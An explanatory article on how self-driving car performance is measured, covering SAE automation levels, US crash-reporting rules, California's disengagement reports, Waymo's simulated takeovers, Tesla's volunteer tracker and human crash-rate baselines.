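# Measuring progress in self-driving cars: interventions, crash rates and what counts as success

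## What is a self-driving car, and what can be counted about it?

A self-driving car is one that its own hardware and software can drive, with no person steering, braking or watching traffic. People use the phrase much more broadly in everyday speech. It can mean a taxi with nobody in the front seat, such as those that Waymo, owned by Google's parent Alphabet, runs in Phoenix, San Francisco and other American cities. It can also mean a private car that steers and brakes while the owner supervises, such as a Tesla running the company's FSD (Supervised) software.

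Engineers, regulators and critics disagree about how good self-driving cars have become, partly because they look at different numbers. Some count the miles a car covers before a human has to take over. Others compare its crashes per mile with those of human drivers, or ask how much of the road network it can handle alone. None of these figures means much unless we know what kind of system produced it and who was watching the road.

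### Who is watching the road?

The usual vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) sorts driving automation into six levels, numbered 0 to 5. The simplest way to understand them is to ask who is responsible for watching the road.

At Levels 0, 1 and 2, the human driver is responsible, even when the car is steering and braking. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator, tells drivers "You drive, you monitor". From Level 3 upward, the system monitors the road itself, and engineers call it an automated driving system (ADS). If a Level 3 system cannot continue, it asks a person to take over and keeps driving for at least several seconds while that person gets ready. A Level 4 or 5 system must handle the situation without a person's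 help, for instance by pulling onto the shoulder and stopping.

| Level | Who steers and controls speed | Who watches the road | Who copes when the system cannot go on | Where it works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Driver | Driver | Driver | Not applicable |
| 1 | Driver and system share the work | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 2 | System | Driver | Driver | Limited conditions |
| 3 | System | System | A person, when asked | Limited conditions |
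| 4 | System | System | System | Limited conditions |
| 5 | System | System | System | Wherever a person could drive |

Tesla's FSD (Supervised) is a Level 2 driver-assistance system. It may steer through a whole trip, but the owner is still the driver and has to catch its mistakes. NHTSA advises that even the most automated car on sale to consumers needs the driver's undivided attention. A Waymo taxi is a Level 4 vehicle. The people in it are passengers, and the car drives the same way if they fall asleep. By the end of June 2026, Waymo had logged 271.3 million "rider-only" miles, its term for miles with no human driver in the car.

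Nobody has built a Level 5 car, which would have to drive anywhere in its region of the world, in any conditions that an ordinary driver could reasonably manage. SAE International's definition does not require it to drive in white-out snowstorms, on flooded roads or on glare ice, which would stop a person too. A car would still count as Level 5 if it stayed inside the United States only for legal reasons.

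Two features of the SAE levels make numbers harder to compare. First, a level describes what the maker intends the system to do, and there is no test to confirm it. A Level 4 prototype is therefore still Level 4 when a safety driver, an employee who sits behind the wheel and takes over when necessary, supervises it on public roads. Its miles are ADS miles but not driverless miles, and its crash record omits any crash the safety driver prevents. Second, SAE International warns against reading Level 4 as "better" than Level 2, because the levels describe how driving is divided between the person and the system, not how well either does its share.

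The same standard advises against the term "self-driving". Some people use it to mean that no driver is present, others that no person is doing the driving, and others that the system is doing at least part of it.

### Where the car can drive, and who helps it

Every system from Level 1 to Level 4 has an operational design domain, which is the set of places, road types, speeds, weather and hours its maker designed it for. One example in the standard is a vehicle that works only inside a military base, in daylight, at no more than 25 miles per hour. A geofence is the mapped boundary within which a car may drive itself, so it is one part of the operational design domain. The limits usually reflect what the technology can do, but a company may also set them for business reasons, such as to serve areas where it expects to find paying customers.

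A system's automation level alone gives little idea of how hard the driving is. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have met the definition of Level 4 for decades, because nothing else can get onto the track. A Level 3 system that handles open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather has a far harder task.

The same caution applies to safety records. Waymo operates in cities with no appreciable snow, so its crash record contains no evidence about driving in snow. Waymo compares that record with figures for human drivers in the same areas, which makes the comparison fairer but limits the result to similar places.

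A car with nobody in the driver's seat may still get help from a person elsewhere, in two ways. In remote assistance, the person gives the car information or advice, and the car continues to do all the driving. SAE International gives the example of a car that stops for a large object in its lane. A remote assistant sees through the car's cameras that the object is an empty bag and tells the car it can proceed. In remote driving, the person steers, brakes and accelerates in real time. SAE's standard does not count this as automation, since a human is driving.

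A system that relies even occasionally on a remote human to take over when it gets into difficulty is at Level 3, even if the front seat is empty. A mile with nobody at the wheel is evidence about the software only if nobody was driving remotely either.

### Events and miles

Any measure of how well these cars drive combines a count of events with an amount of exposure. The events may be crashes, injuries or interventions. An intervention is any moment when a human takes over from the system or overrides it. Until its 2026 rules, California required companies testing there to report a version of interventions, which it called disengagements. Exposure is the amount of driving in which the events could have happened, and researchers nearly always measure it in miles. Dividing events by miles gives a rate.

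Crash counts can mislead if they leave out the miles driven. If a fleet has ten crashes one year and twenty the next, but drives four times as far in the second year, its crash rate has halved. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (2026), a paper on measuring AI systems already in use, ranks studies that account for exposure above plain incident reports as a basis for comparison. It adds that per-mile comparisons still depend on the human figures chosen, the geography and the operational design domain.

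Crashes need to be counted as carefully as miles. Waymo gives the example of two human drivers who each cover 100 miles and then hit each other. Together they have had one crash in 200 miles, or half a crash per 100 miles. An automated car that covers 100 miles and collides with someone outside its fleet has had one crash per 100 miles, which looks twice as bad, although it has done exactly as well as either human. The error comes from counting collisions for the humans and vehicles for the automated car. The crashed-vehicle rate avoids this by dividing the number of vehicles involved in crashes by the miles driven. The two humans then have two crashed vehicles in 200 miles, the same rate as the automated car.

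### Crashes per mile and miles per crash

Two crashes per million miles is the same rate as 500,000 miles per crash. Companies often prefer the second form because it rises as the cars improve. The two forms mislead in different ways.

The RAVE checklist, a set of recommended practices for studies that compare automated and human crash records, contains an example that Waymo quotes on its safety data page. One automated system drives 1 million miles per crash, against 750,000 for the humans it is compared with. Another drives 500,000 miles per crash, against 250,000 for its own human comparison. Both are ahead by 250,000 miles, so they seem to have made the same improvement. Converted into crashes per million miles, the figures look quite different:

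| | Automated system | Human comparison | Crashes avoided per million miles | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First system | 1.00 | 1.33 | 0.33 | 25% |
| Second system | 2.00 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 50% |

Over the same distance, the second system prevents six times as many crashes as the first. This is hard to see from miles per crash, because each extra mile between crashes prevents fewer crashes as the figure grows. Going from 10,000 to 20,000 miles per crash eliminates 50 crashes in every million miles. Going from 1 million to 2 million eliminates half a crash over the same distance, though the increase in miles per crash is 100 times as large. Miles per gallon has the same problem, which is why some researchers prefer gallons per 100 miles.

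Crashes per million miles avoids that distortion, and the checklist recommends it, but it also has weaknesses. For rare events, the rates are such small decimals that most readers cannot tell them apart, so a fall from 0.02 to 0.01 looks negligible even though the rate has halved. People also tend to quote only the percentage reduction. In the example above, the second system has the larger reduction but crashes twice as often per mile as the first. Its reduction is larger because the human drivers it was compared with crashed much more often, perhaps on more dangerous streets.

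A fleet's average number of miles per crash depends partly on where it drives. Suppose a company's cars crash once every 100,000 miles in the city and once every million miles on freeways, and split their driving evenly between the two. They would have eleven crashes in 2 million miles, or one every 182,000 miles or so. Averaging the two distances would wrongly give 550,000 miles per crash. If the company then did nine-tenths of its driving on freeways, the overall figure would rise to about 526,000 miles per crash without any change to the software.

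### What companies must report

In the United States, the main public record of crashes involving these systems comes from a federal order, NHTSA's Standing General Order, which the agency first issued in June 2021 and has amended three times. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on June 16, 2025 and runs for three years from its signing that April.

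The manufacturers and operators that the agency names must file reports. They range from ordinary carmakers to developers of driverless trucks and shuttles. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice published in May, put their number at 106. Car owners and independent dealers do not have to report.

A crash on a public road falls under the order if the system was engaged at any point from 30 seconds before the crash until it ended. The window is there because drivers need time to take back control and may be confused about who is driving. It also stops a company from leaving out a crash because the software switched itself off just before the impact. For both ADS and Level 2 driver assistance, the company has five days to report a crash that involves any of the following:

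- a death, or a person taken to a hospital for treatment
- an air bag deployment in any of the vehicles
- a blow to a pedestrian, cyclist, motorcyclist or other vulnerable road user

Companies must also report a crash within five days if their vehicle has an ADS and any vehicle has to be towed away. They must report less serious ADS crashes by the middle of the following month if the damage is likely to exceed $1,000. Below that amount, they report a crash only if their vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved. Prototypes with safety drivers count as ADS vehicles. A crash also counts if the ADS vehicle touched nothing but allegedly contributed to someone else's collision, for example by braking suddenly.

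The 2025 amendment reduced these duties. It added the $1,000 threshold, which excludes many minor crashes in which another driver hits a stationary automated car. NHTSA's page on the order, *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, lists the other changes: usually only one company now has to report a given crash, updates are due only when there is new information, and a company with nothing to report in a month no longer has to file a form saying so. Because of the threshold, a drop in reported ADS crashes after June 2025 would not by itself show better driving.

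The order does not require companies to disclose how far their vehicles travel or how many they have on the road. Several organizations pressed for changes to the reporting rules in the spring of 2026, and NHTSA declined to make any for now. It described the order as an early-warning system for safety defects, not a means of "apples-to-apples" comparison, and argued that collecting total mileage would change the order's focus and add to the burden on companies. The agency can still demand mileage data when it investigates a particular company, and it plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation.

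Raw crash totals can be very misleading. NHTSA expects about 5,425 reportable ADS crashes a year, against 3,704 reports for Level 2 driver assistance. These totals don't show that driver assistance is safer, because the ADS total includes minor damage that the Level 2 total leaves out, and Level 2 systems are already in millions of cars. Many Level 2 crashes also probably go unreported. Most of these cars belong to private owners, and NHTSA notes that a manufacturer whose vehicles transmit little data may never hear about a crash unless the customer calls. A company that collects more data can therefore appear less safe because it learns of more crashes.

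Outsiders who want to calculate a crash rate must therefore get the mileage elsewhere, generally from what a company chooses to publish. Waymo posts its driverless mileage by city, from 92.1 million miles in Phoenix to 8.6 million in Atlanta. It also lists the identification numbers of its federal crash reports, so other researchers can match the crashes to the miles and calculate the rates themselves.

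## How much do miles per intervention tell us?

The distance a self-driving car went between interventions was the best-known public measure of its performance before any company had driven enough miles without a human at the wheel to compare its crashes with those of ordinary drivers. Journalists and campaigners mostly quoted figures from California, which for more than ten years required companies testing on its roads to report them.

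### California's disengagement reports

California legalized testing of self-driving cars on public roads in 2012, and the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) issued its first testing rules in 2014. Every company with a testing permit had to report its autonomous mileage each year and list each disengagement with its cause. The first reports covered September 2014 to November 2015.

The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a hearing, gives the legal definition of a disengagement. A company had to report one when its technology failed, or when safe operation required the test driver to switch off the autonomous mode and "take immediate manual control". For a car with nobody at the wheel, it had to report one when the safety of the car, its occupants or the public required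 someone to deactivate the system.

The intervention count depends heavily on the meaning of "required". Suppose a safety driver brakes because a cyclist ahead looks unsteady, and the cyclist then rides on in a straight line. People could disagree about whether safety required that takeover, and the company filing the report makes that judgment.

Waymo and the California DMV disagreed about how broad the state's old rule was. *Waymo Public Road Safety Performance Data* (Schwall, Daniel and colleagues, 2020), written by Waymo employees, described California's definition as narrow, covering only certain safety-relevant takeovers. The DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026), which explains the state's new rules, says the old requirement covered any deactivation, "including precautionary or routine interventions".

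The descriptions in the reports also varied between companies. *Areas of Improvement for Autonomous Vehicles* (Ward, 2024) examines 6,584 disengagements that 21 companies reported for 2023. It found only 312 distinct descriptions, because each company generally reused the wording of its own template. An earlier team tried to turn the reports into virtual driving tests, but found that many contained too little information to reconstruct what had happened.

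Studies disagree about how often the person, rather than the car, starts a disengagement. Song, Chitturi and Noyce (2021) reviewed earlier studies in *Automated Vehicle Crash Sequences*. People started about half of the disengagements in a sample of Waymo's reports from 2014 to 2016, but a quarter in a later sample covering several companies. A third study, which Ward cites, put the share at 80% in reports up to 2020. The samples cover different companies and years, which may explain some of the variation, but the share would be unlikely to vary this much if a disengagement meant the same thing everywhere.

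People still divided miles by disengagements and ranked the results. According to The Verge Today's *California dmv self driving car disengagement report data*, Waymo drove 1.45 million miles in California in 2019 and reported 0.076 disengagements per 1,000 miles, or about one every 13,200 miles. Cruise, the robotaxi company that General Motors then owned, reported 0.082, or about one every 12,200 miles. Aurora, which drove only 13,429 miles, reported 10.6, or about one every 94 miles.

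All three companies objected to the measure, including the two that did well on it. Waymo said the measure gave no relevant insight into its technology. Cruise called it a myth that disengagements show whether a car is ready for commercial service, and Aurora called the measure "misguided". Reporters used the figures anyway because companies published little else.

Cruise's later history supports its objection. The company almost matched Waymo on miles per intervention in the 2019 figures. In October 2023 another driver hit a pedestrian and threw the person into the path of a Cruise car, which stopped and then dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. The DMV revoked Cruise's driverless permit, and the company never got it back.

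### The last full year

The last full year of reports runs from December 2024 to November 2025. *New CA DMV Numbers Show Uber Robotaxi Partner Nuro Could Not Go*, a press release from the California campaign group Consumer Watchdog, gives the totals for three companies that logged many of the miles. Zoox is Amazon's robotaxi company, and Nuro supplies the driving technology for Uber's planned robotaxi service.

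| | Miles | Disengagements | Miles per disengagement | Disengagements per 100,000 miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoox | 1,213,646 | 20 | 60,682 | 1.6 |
| Waymo | 3,346,709 | 174 | 19,234 | 5.2 |
| Nuro | 157,561 | 244 | 646 | 154.9 |

In the table, Zoox drove about three times as many miles per disengagement as Waymo, which by then was carrying more than a million driverless passenger trips a month in California. The gap is too large to be due to chance. At Zoox's rate, Waymo would have had about 55 disengagements over its 3.3 million miles, but it had 174. Several factors other than software quality could explain the difference.

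In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California Logged More Than 9 Million Test* (2026), the press release that came with the figures, the California DMV describes the reports as a way to see what each permit holder is doing and warns against using them to compare companies.

### Why the figures do not rank the companies

Disengagements depend as much on the safety driver as on the car. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements than a company with identical software that asks its drivers to wait and see whether the car can handle the situation. Ward's review describes test drivers taking over because a maneuver made them uncomfortable, or as a precaution because they did not trust the car. A study of reports up to 2019 found that disengagements started by the car became rarer as companies gained experience, while the rate of manual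 ones stayed high.

Using miles per intervention to measure progress also creates a poor incentive. A company could improve its figure by telling its safety drivers to intervene later, which would make testing more dangerous for everyone nearby.

Cars need more help in some places than in others, and companies choose where they test. A study that Ward cites, covering reports up to November 2018, found that cars were less likely to disengage on streets than on freeways, though one might expect busy city streets to produce the most disengagements. It is therefore hard to guess whether a company's choice of roads has raised or lowered its miles per intervention. For this reason, the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (2025) asked for mileage by area, road type and time of day in its comments on the DMV's draft rules.

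Engineers sometimes cause a failure on purpose to see how the car and the safety driver respond. Researchers call the result a planned disengagement. According to Song and colleagues, not every company clearly separated planned, manual and automatic disengagements before 2018, so a company that tested its cars harder could look worse than one that did not.

Companies update their software throughout the year, and an annual average mixes all the versions together. Nuro went from 2,044 miles per disengagement in 2024 to 646 in 2025, while its mileage fell by a quarter. Consumer Watchdog took this as a sign that Nuro wasn't ready to carry passengers. That may be right, but a company preparing a new robotaxi service might also be trying out new software or moving to harder streets, and either could produce the same drop. We can't tell which explanation is right from the two averages alone.

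The biggest gap in the figures is that companies had to report disengagements only during testing, not in commercial service under a deployment permit. The California State Assembly paper credits only Waymo with such a service and says it drove 61.5 million miles between 2023 and the third quarter of 2025. The table above covers 3.3 million miles from one year, so it leaves out most of Waymo's driving, including the areas and conditions in which Waymo trusts its software enough to charge for rides.

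Some test miles seem to be missing from the table too. The three companies' miles total 4.7 million, but the DMV counted more than 9 million test miles that year. According to the Assembly paper, 4.192 million of those were driverless. Subtracting them brings the DMV's count close to the table's total, which suggests that the table covers mainly cars with a safety driver on board.

The yearly totals change for similar reasons. The California DMV's *Over 4 Million Test Miles Logged by Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders* (2025) shows test mileage falling from more than 9 million to 4,498,066 in the year to November 2024. It rose above 9 million again the following year. Waymo's commercial service in California was growing while test mileage fell, so the test totals alone could have given the false impression that self-driving cars were disappearing from the state.

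### What a takeover prevents

Even if every company counted disengagements the same way, a disengagement would not be the same as an avoided crash. The great majority of takeovers happen when no crash is imminent. The safety driver may be uneasy, or the car may be in the wrong lane or stuck behind a parked truck.

Song and colleagues cite two studies of the early California reports. One found that 0.8% of disengagements led to a crash, and the other found one crash for every 178 disengagements, or about 0.6%. These figures include only crashes that happened. To judge the car on its own, we would also need to know how many crashes the safety drivers prevented.

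Crashes also happen without a disengagement. Song and colleagues found a disengagement in only 24% of 168 California crashes from 2015 to 2019 in which the car had been driving itself. The most typical pattern was a collision after the automated car had stopped, and 62% of the crashes were rear-end collisions. A safety driver waiting at a red light can do little about a car coming up from behind, so a fleet could have a very low disengagement rate and still get hit often.

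Occasionally the disengagement itself is dangerous. In October 2021 a test car from Pony.ai hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its automated system shutting down. A rounding error had caused the software to wrongly detect a mismatch between the car's location and its map. In the annual figures, that event would count the same as a driver's precautionary tap on the brakes.

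### Waymo's simulated takeovers

One way to improve the measure is to ask, for each takeover, what the car would have done if the person had not intervened. Schwall and colleagues did this for 6.1 million miles that Waymo cars drove in the Phoenix area in 2019 with trained operators behind the wheel. They also included 65,000 driverless miles from January 2019 to September 2020. The cars drove only on roads with speed limits of 45 miles per hour or less, and not in heavy rain or dust storms.

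Waymo loaded the car's position, speed and acceleration at the moment of the takeover into a simulator, along with its recorded sensor data, and let the driving software continue for a few seconds. Waymo used the software version that had been running in the car at the time. Newer software would have done better, partly because Waymo had improved it by studying these same takeovers.

Waymo then checked whether the simulated car ever overlapped with the recorded position of another road user. An overlap does not always mean a crash, because the other person would have reacted to what the car did. Schwall and colleagues give the example of a car that starts to slow for a pedestrian on the sidewalk. The operator sees that the pedestrian isn't going to cross, takes over and speeds up again. If the simulated car keeps slowing instead, the driver behind will appear to hit it, because that driver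 had no reason to brake in the recording. In such cases Waymo replaced the recorded behavior with a model of how people brake and swerve to avoid a collision. If the vehicles still collided, it estimated how severe the impact would have been.

The team found 47 contacts, 18 real and 29 simulated. The total includes every touch, even a pedestrian walking into the side of a stationary car.

| Type of contact | Actual | Simulated |
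|---|---|---|
| Rear-end | 14 | 2 |
| Angled, as when paths cross at a junction | 1 | 14 |
| Sideswipe in the same direction | 1 | 9 |
| Head-on | 0 | 1 |
| Reversing | 1 | 1 |
| Pedestrian or cyclist touching the Waymo car | 1 | 2 |
| Total | 18 | 29 |

The actual contacts alone would give a very misleading picture of the software. Nearly all were rear-end collisions, most at low speed, in which another vehicle hit the Waymo. Almost all the angled crashes, which tend to be more dangerous, occurred only in simulation because the operators took over before they could happen. Of the eight contacts severe enough to set off an air bag in at least one vehicle, five were simulated. There was about one actual contact per 340,000 miles, or one per 130,000 including the simulated ones.

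The study's simulations also showed no contact in more than 99.9% of takeovers, so very few takeovers prevented a collision. Schwall and colleagues do not give the total number of takeovers, but we can work out a minimum. They report 27 takeovers that led to contact only in simulation. If these were less than 0.1% of the total, there were more than 27,000 takeovers in 6.1 million miles, or at least one every 226 miles. Waymo's California reports for the same year showed one every 13,200 miles. The places were different, but much of the gap must come from the definition, since the Phoenix study counted every time anyone switched the system off.

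The result depends on several assumptions, most importantly about how other people would behave. Waymo's model gave a single fixed response to each situation, but real drivers vary. A real driver might have reacted sooner and avoided a simulated crash, or might have been looking at a phone and crashed where the simulation showed no collision. In the head-on case, a car was coming the wrong way down the Waymo's lane late at night. The team assumed that its driver was too impaired or tired to react, so in the simulation the car hit the Waymo at 29 miles per hour after the Waymo had braked to a stop.

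The simulation also ended at the first impact, so it left out any second collision. Waymo owned the model of human reactions, which limits how far outsiders can check it. As Schwall and colleagues acknowledge, 6.1 million miles is too little driving to draw useful conclusions about the rate of severe crashes. Even so, their 47 contacts are far better evidence about the software than a bare count of takeovers, because each one comes with an account of what would have happened and how bad it would have been.

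### "Critical" interventions and Tesla's volunteers

An easier fix is to count only serious interventions. Most people now discuss Tesla's FSD (Supervised) this way. Tesla publishes no disengagement data, so the public figures come from volunteers.

The main source of miles-per-intervention figures for Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) software is the FSD Community Tracker, hosted by Elias Martinez, an early tester of the software. Drivers log problems on the car's screen during a trip and upload them later (Hetzner 2025, *'Elon is gambling'*). Volkswagen's head of autonomous mobility has praised the tracker as a benchmark. Elon Musk, Tesla's chief executive, has cited it as proof of progress while declining to release Tesla's own figures.

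The FSD Community Tracker defines a critical disengagement as one that involves a safety issue, such as avoiding an accident, running a red light or stop sign, or driving on the wrong side of the road. Disengagements for a wrong lane, a bad merge or courtesy to another driver are non-critical. The site doesn't count a light tap on the accelerator as a disengagement. It calls this an "intervention", using the word more narrowly than usual.

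The driver decides which category applies, usually within moments of a scare and with no way to know what the car would have done next. A nervous driver and a relaxed one may record the same event differently, and nobody runs a simulation afterward to check.

The volunteers are not typical drivers either, as they are mostly experienced and enthusiastic users in North America. Once they have reported more than 1,000 miles on a version, the site ranks them by the share of their drives with no disengagement, and top contributors get weekly recognition. This rewards drivers for picking easy routes or putting up with dubious maneuvers, though there is no evidence of how many do so.

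The numbers have moved around a great deal:

- In January 2025, Musk praised a chart that showed highway miles per critical intervention rising from 85 on version 12.5 to 724 on version 13.2, as Fortune (2025) reported.
- When volunteers had logged almost twice as many miles on version 13, the highway figure fell from 723 to 624, according to the electric-car news site Electrek. The overall figure was 489, against an average of 183 for version 12.5. That is an improvement of about 2.7 times, where Tesla had promised five to six.
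- By July 2025, Hetzner put version 13.2.9 at about 340 miles across city and highway driving.
- In June 2026, the average for version 14 was about 1,950 miles, according to Roth, in *The Tracker Shows a Collapse*, a blog analysis of the tracker's underlying data.

Tesla's version 14.1 reached 9,300 city miles per critical disengagement, but the figure fell sharply when Tesla released version 14.2 widely. Roth concluded that the peak had been a fluke of small numbers and that the later, lower figure was closer to the truth. The 9,300 figure came from a small group of people with early access, who had driven so little that one more critical event could have halved it. Roth also compared 17 volunteers who had usable data on both version 13 and version 14. For 12 of them, the share of drives without a critical disengagement was at least as high on version 14.

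That explanation is convincing for the peak. Roth is less persuasive in ruling out the effect of inexperienced newcomers, who arrived in large numbers when Tesla gave owners a free trial of version 14.2. Roth excluded volunteers with under 50 miles, which barely changed the results, but a person can pass 50 miles in a day or two and still be a beginner. The 17 volunteers are also an unusual group, because Roth could include only people with at least one critical disengagement on each version. In 76% of the version 14 records, the volunteer had never had one.

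Even if we accept the figure of 1,950 miles per intervention, we can't estimate how often the car would crash unsupervised without knowing what share of interventions prevented a crash. Ashok Elluswamy, who runs Tesla's FSD program, has said that critical interventions need to be as rare as human collisions, which Electrek, citing NHTSA, puts at one every 700,000 miles. That target is demanding because it counts every critical intervention as a crash. If only one in 100 would have become a crash, the car would go 195,000 miles per crash, much worse than the human figure. If it were one in 1,000, the car would go 1.95 million miles per crash, nearly three times the human figure. We can't tell from the public data which ratio is closer to the truth.

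Roth converts disengagements to crashes by dividing Tesla's claimed 5.3 million supervised miles per major crash by 1,950 miles per critical disengagement, which gives about 2,700 critical disengagements per major crash. But those crashes happened with a human ready to take over, so the ratio shows how rarely a supervised car crashes. We can't infer from it how many of the 2,700 takeovers prevented a crash.

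### Where the measure still helps

Interventions are most useful to a team that wants to know whether its own car is improving in the same place. *Autonomous Vehicle Benchmarking using Unbiased Metrics* (Paz, Lai and colleagues, 2020) shows the kind of controls this comparison requires. The team's small electric vehicle delivered mail on two fixed routes around the University of California San Diego campus in the summer and fall of 2019. The same safety driver made every intervention, and a device in the vehicle recorded exactly when the automated system was on.

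Over 56 autonomous miles, the vehicle went an average of 380 meters between interventions. The team also mapped every intervention to show trouble spots, and separated ordinary roads from alleys and walkways shared with pedestrians. Engineers can use this detail to see what to fix, which they cannot do with an annual average.

Even in such a controlled setting, the distance between interventions fell by about a third, from 414 meters in summer to 283 in fall. The researchers attributed this to heavier traffic on the routes after students returned to campus. If the team had changed its software in September, it could easily have blamed the new version for the drop.

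Waymo reuses takeovers to test different versions of its software in the same traffic. According to Schwall and colleagues, it adds each takeover to a library of scenarios and runs future software through them. Engineers can then see whether a new version handles a situation that once made a person step in.

A bad figure is also more informative than a good one. A car that needs a person to prevent something dangerous every few hundred miles isn't ready to drive without one, however cautious its supervisors are. A single event can be enough to show this. Hetzner reported that in July 2025 a Tesla robotaxi in Austin failed to stop for a railroad crossing as a train approached, and the safety monitor had to halt it. As the figure improves, it gets harder to interpret, because the remaining interventions are rare and a growing share of them may be mere caution.

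### Why California dropped the reports

The DMV's formal proposal of April 2025 still included disengagements, which companies would have had to report when applying for driverless permits. Companies opposed this as a group, arguing that other measures were more closely linked to safety. The DMV agreed in December 2025, and its final rules took effect in stages from April 28, 2026. Companies now report system failures, stranded vehicles, hard braking and total mileage instead.

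The California DMV says it removed the disengagement reports because they "did not provide meaningful safety insights". It says disengagements overlapped with the new categories but also included voluntary or routine takeovers. The DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* (2025) adds that the companies and others who commented had wanted to avoid the burden of reporting such events.

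The R Street Institute's *Skepticism of driverless car hype is warranted but shouldn’t sacrifice innovation* reports that many people who followed the technology closely, including a member of the institute's staff, had long opposed the reporting requirement as "garbage in, garbage out".

Those who wanted to keep the reports mostly agreed that the data were flawed. The San Francisco County Transportation Authority listed disengagement rates among the minimum that the DMV should collect, alongside rates of collisions, injuries, deaths and stranded vehicles. It wanted companies to report them every month for both testing and commercial service, since nobody can follow a company's safety record if the reported data change when its permit does. The authority also pointed out that the draft asked for one year's collisions but the total mileage over the whole life of the permit, so nobody could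 calculate a collision rate from them.

State legislators had already tried to extend the reports. From July 2025, Assembly Bill 3061 would have required companies to report disengagements in commercial service as well as in testing, according to the legislative database LegiPlex. The governor vetoed the bill, which the transportation authority attributes to concerns about the timetable.

Transparency was the other argument for keeping the reports. Consumer Watchdog had earlier called them critical to understanding the state of the technology, and they contained some of the few testing figures that every company had to publish in the same place each year. A commenter on California's rules for driverless testing had suggested a middle course, urging the California DMV to give companies more direction so that their reports would be more specific and consistent, according to the department's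 *Final Statement of Reasons* for those rules.

The new category of system failures covers only takeovers that respond to a malfunction or degraded performance. This stricter definition excludes routine takeovers, but it still relies on the company's judgment. If the software is running normally but misjudges a gap in traffic, and the safety driver brakes in time, the company has to decide whether the system failed.

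## How often do human drivers crash?

Crashes are easier to define than takeovers, because damage or injury does not depend on how nervous a safety driver was. But a robotaxi's crash rate means little without a human rate to compare it with, and the human rate depends on what we count. For the United States in 2022, it could be one crash per 540,000 miles, 300,000 miles or 140,000 miles.

### Crashes and crashed vehicles

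NHTSA's *Traffic Safety Facts 2022* puts the number of police-reported crashes that year at 5,930,496. Waymo, citing a study by its own researchers, says those crashes involved 10,528,849 vehicles. Americans drove about 3.2 trillion miles that year, so there were 1.9 police-reported crashes per million miles, or one per 540,000 miles. The rate for vehicles involved in those crashes was 3.3 per million miles, or one per 300,000 miles.

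The rates differ because the average crash involves 1.8 vehicles. An automated fleet counts only its own cars and their miles, so the crashed-vehicle rate is the fair comparison.

A fleet with one crash every 400,000 miles would seem to crash about a third more often than people do if compared with the figure of 540,000 miles, but about a quarter less often if compared with 300,000. Waymo points out that it is easy to use the wrong figure, 540,000, because government summaries often list crashes rather than the vehicles in them.

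Neither figure matches the 700,000 miles per collision that Electrek gave as the human record in discussing Tesla's target. The yearly totals in NHTSA's *Summary of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes* (2025) and *Overview of Motor Vehicle Traffic Crashes in 2024* (2026) give between 465,000 and 553,000 miles per police-reported crash for every year from 2014 to 2024. The 700,000 figure must leave out some crashes or use a different definition. Any "US average" that a company prints beside its own results, as Tesla does, is worth checking in the same way.

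NHTSA's best-known figures count people instead. In 2024, 39,254 people died on US roads, or 1.19 per 100 million miles, and about 2.42 million were injured. Waymo argues against using a rate of this kind for a fleet because, as the fleet grows, its cars will more often crash into each other. Both cars' miles then count, but there is only one set of victims, so injuries per mile fall even if each car crashes as often as before. The federal crash reports also record only the worst injury in each crash, so nobody can tell from them how many people a fleet's crashes hurt.

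### Crashes that never reach the police

Police records leave out many crashes. Some drivers exchange phone numbers without calling the police. Others call, but the police decide the damage is too slight for a report. The damage threshold for a report is $300 in Arizona, $1,000 in California and $3,000 in Hawaii.

The usual source for the number of crashes missing from police records is a NHTSA study, *The Economic and Societal Impact of Motor Vehicle Crashes, 2019 (Revised)* (Blincoe, Miller and colleagues, 2023). It estimated that 14.2 million crashes happened in 2019 and that 53% of them never entered police records. The share was 59.7% for crashes that only damaged property and 31.9% for crashes that injured someone.

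Waymo's safety page gives the share of property-damage crashes that police don't record as 60% in one place and 69.7% in another. The original source gives 59.7%, so the higher number looks like a typing error. The choice of figure changes the correction for unrecorded crashes. If police record 40.3% of these crashes, the true number is 2.5 times the recorded one, but if they record only 30.3%, it is 3.3 times.

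For 2022, the National Safety Council, a nonprofit, estimates that 3.05 million vehicles were in injury crashes and 7.40 million were in police-reported crashes that only damaged property. To account for unreported crashes, we divide the injury figure by 0.681 and the property-damage figure by 0.403, which gives 4.5 million and 18.4 million vehicles. Adding the roughly 60,000 vehicles in fatal crashes brings the total to 22.9 million, or 7.2 crashed vehicles per million miles.

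| What we count (US, 2022) | Per million miles | One per |
|---|---|---|
| Police-reported crashes | 1.9 | 540,000 miles |
| Vehicles in police-reported crashes | 3.3 | 300,000 miles |
| Vehicles in all crashes, if 30% go unreported | 4.7 | 210,000 miles |
| Vehicles in all crashes, using the shares from Blincoe and colleagues | 7.2 | 140,000 miles |
| The same, with the mistaken 69.7% | 9.1 | 110,000 miles |

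The 30% in the table comes from NHTSA's *National Telephone Survey of Reported and Unreported Motor Vehicle Crashes*, completed in 2010. The survey collected data on 2,299 crashes, and after weighting the answers, the researchers concluded that about 30% of crashes go unreported. In a similar survey in 1981, the share was 47%.

Blincoe and colleagues used the same survey along with insurers' records, which showed far more damage claims than either the survey or the police data could explain. The team trusted the insurers' records more. The survey also asked whether the driver had told the police, but officers do not always file a report when they are told of a crash. Both points support the higher share. However, the team took its reporting rates from an earlier study of 2010 crashes, so the correction that researchers apply to today's drivers is based on behavior from more than 15 years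 ago.

The National Safety Council estimates that, counting unreported crashes, 23.3 million vehicles were in crashes in 2024, or 7.1 per million miles. This is very close to the corrected figure above, though the Council may draw on some of the same research.

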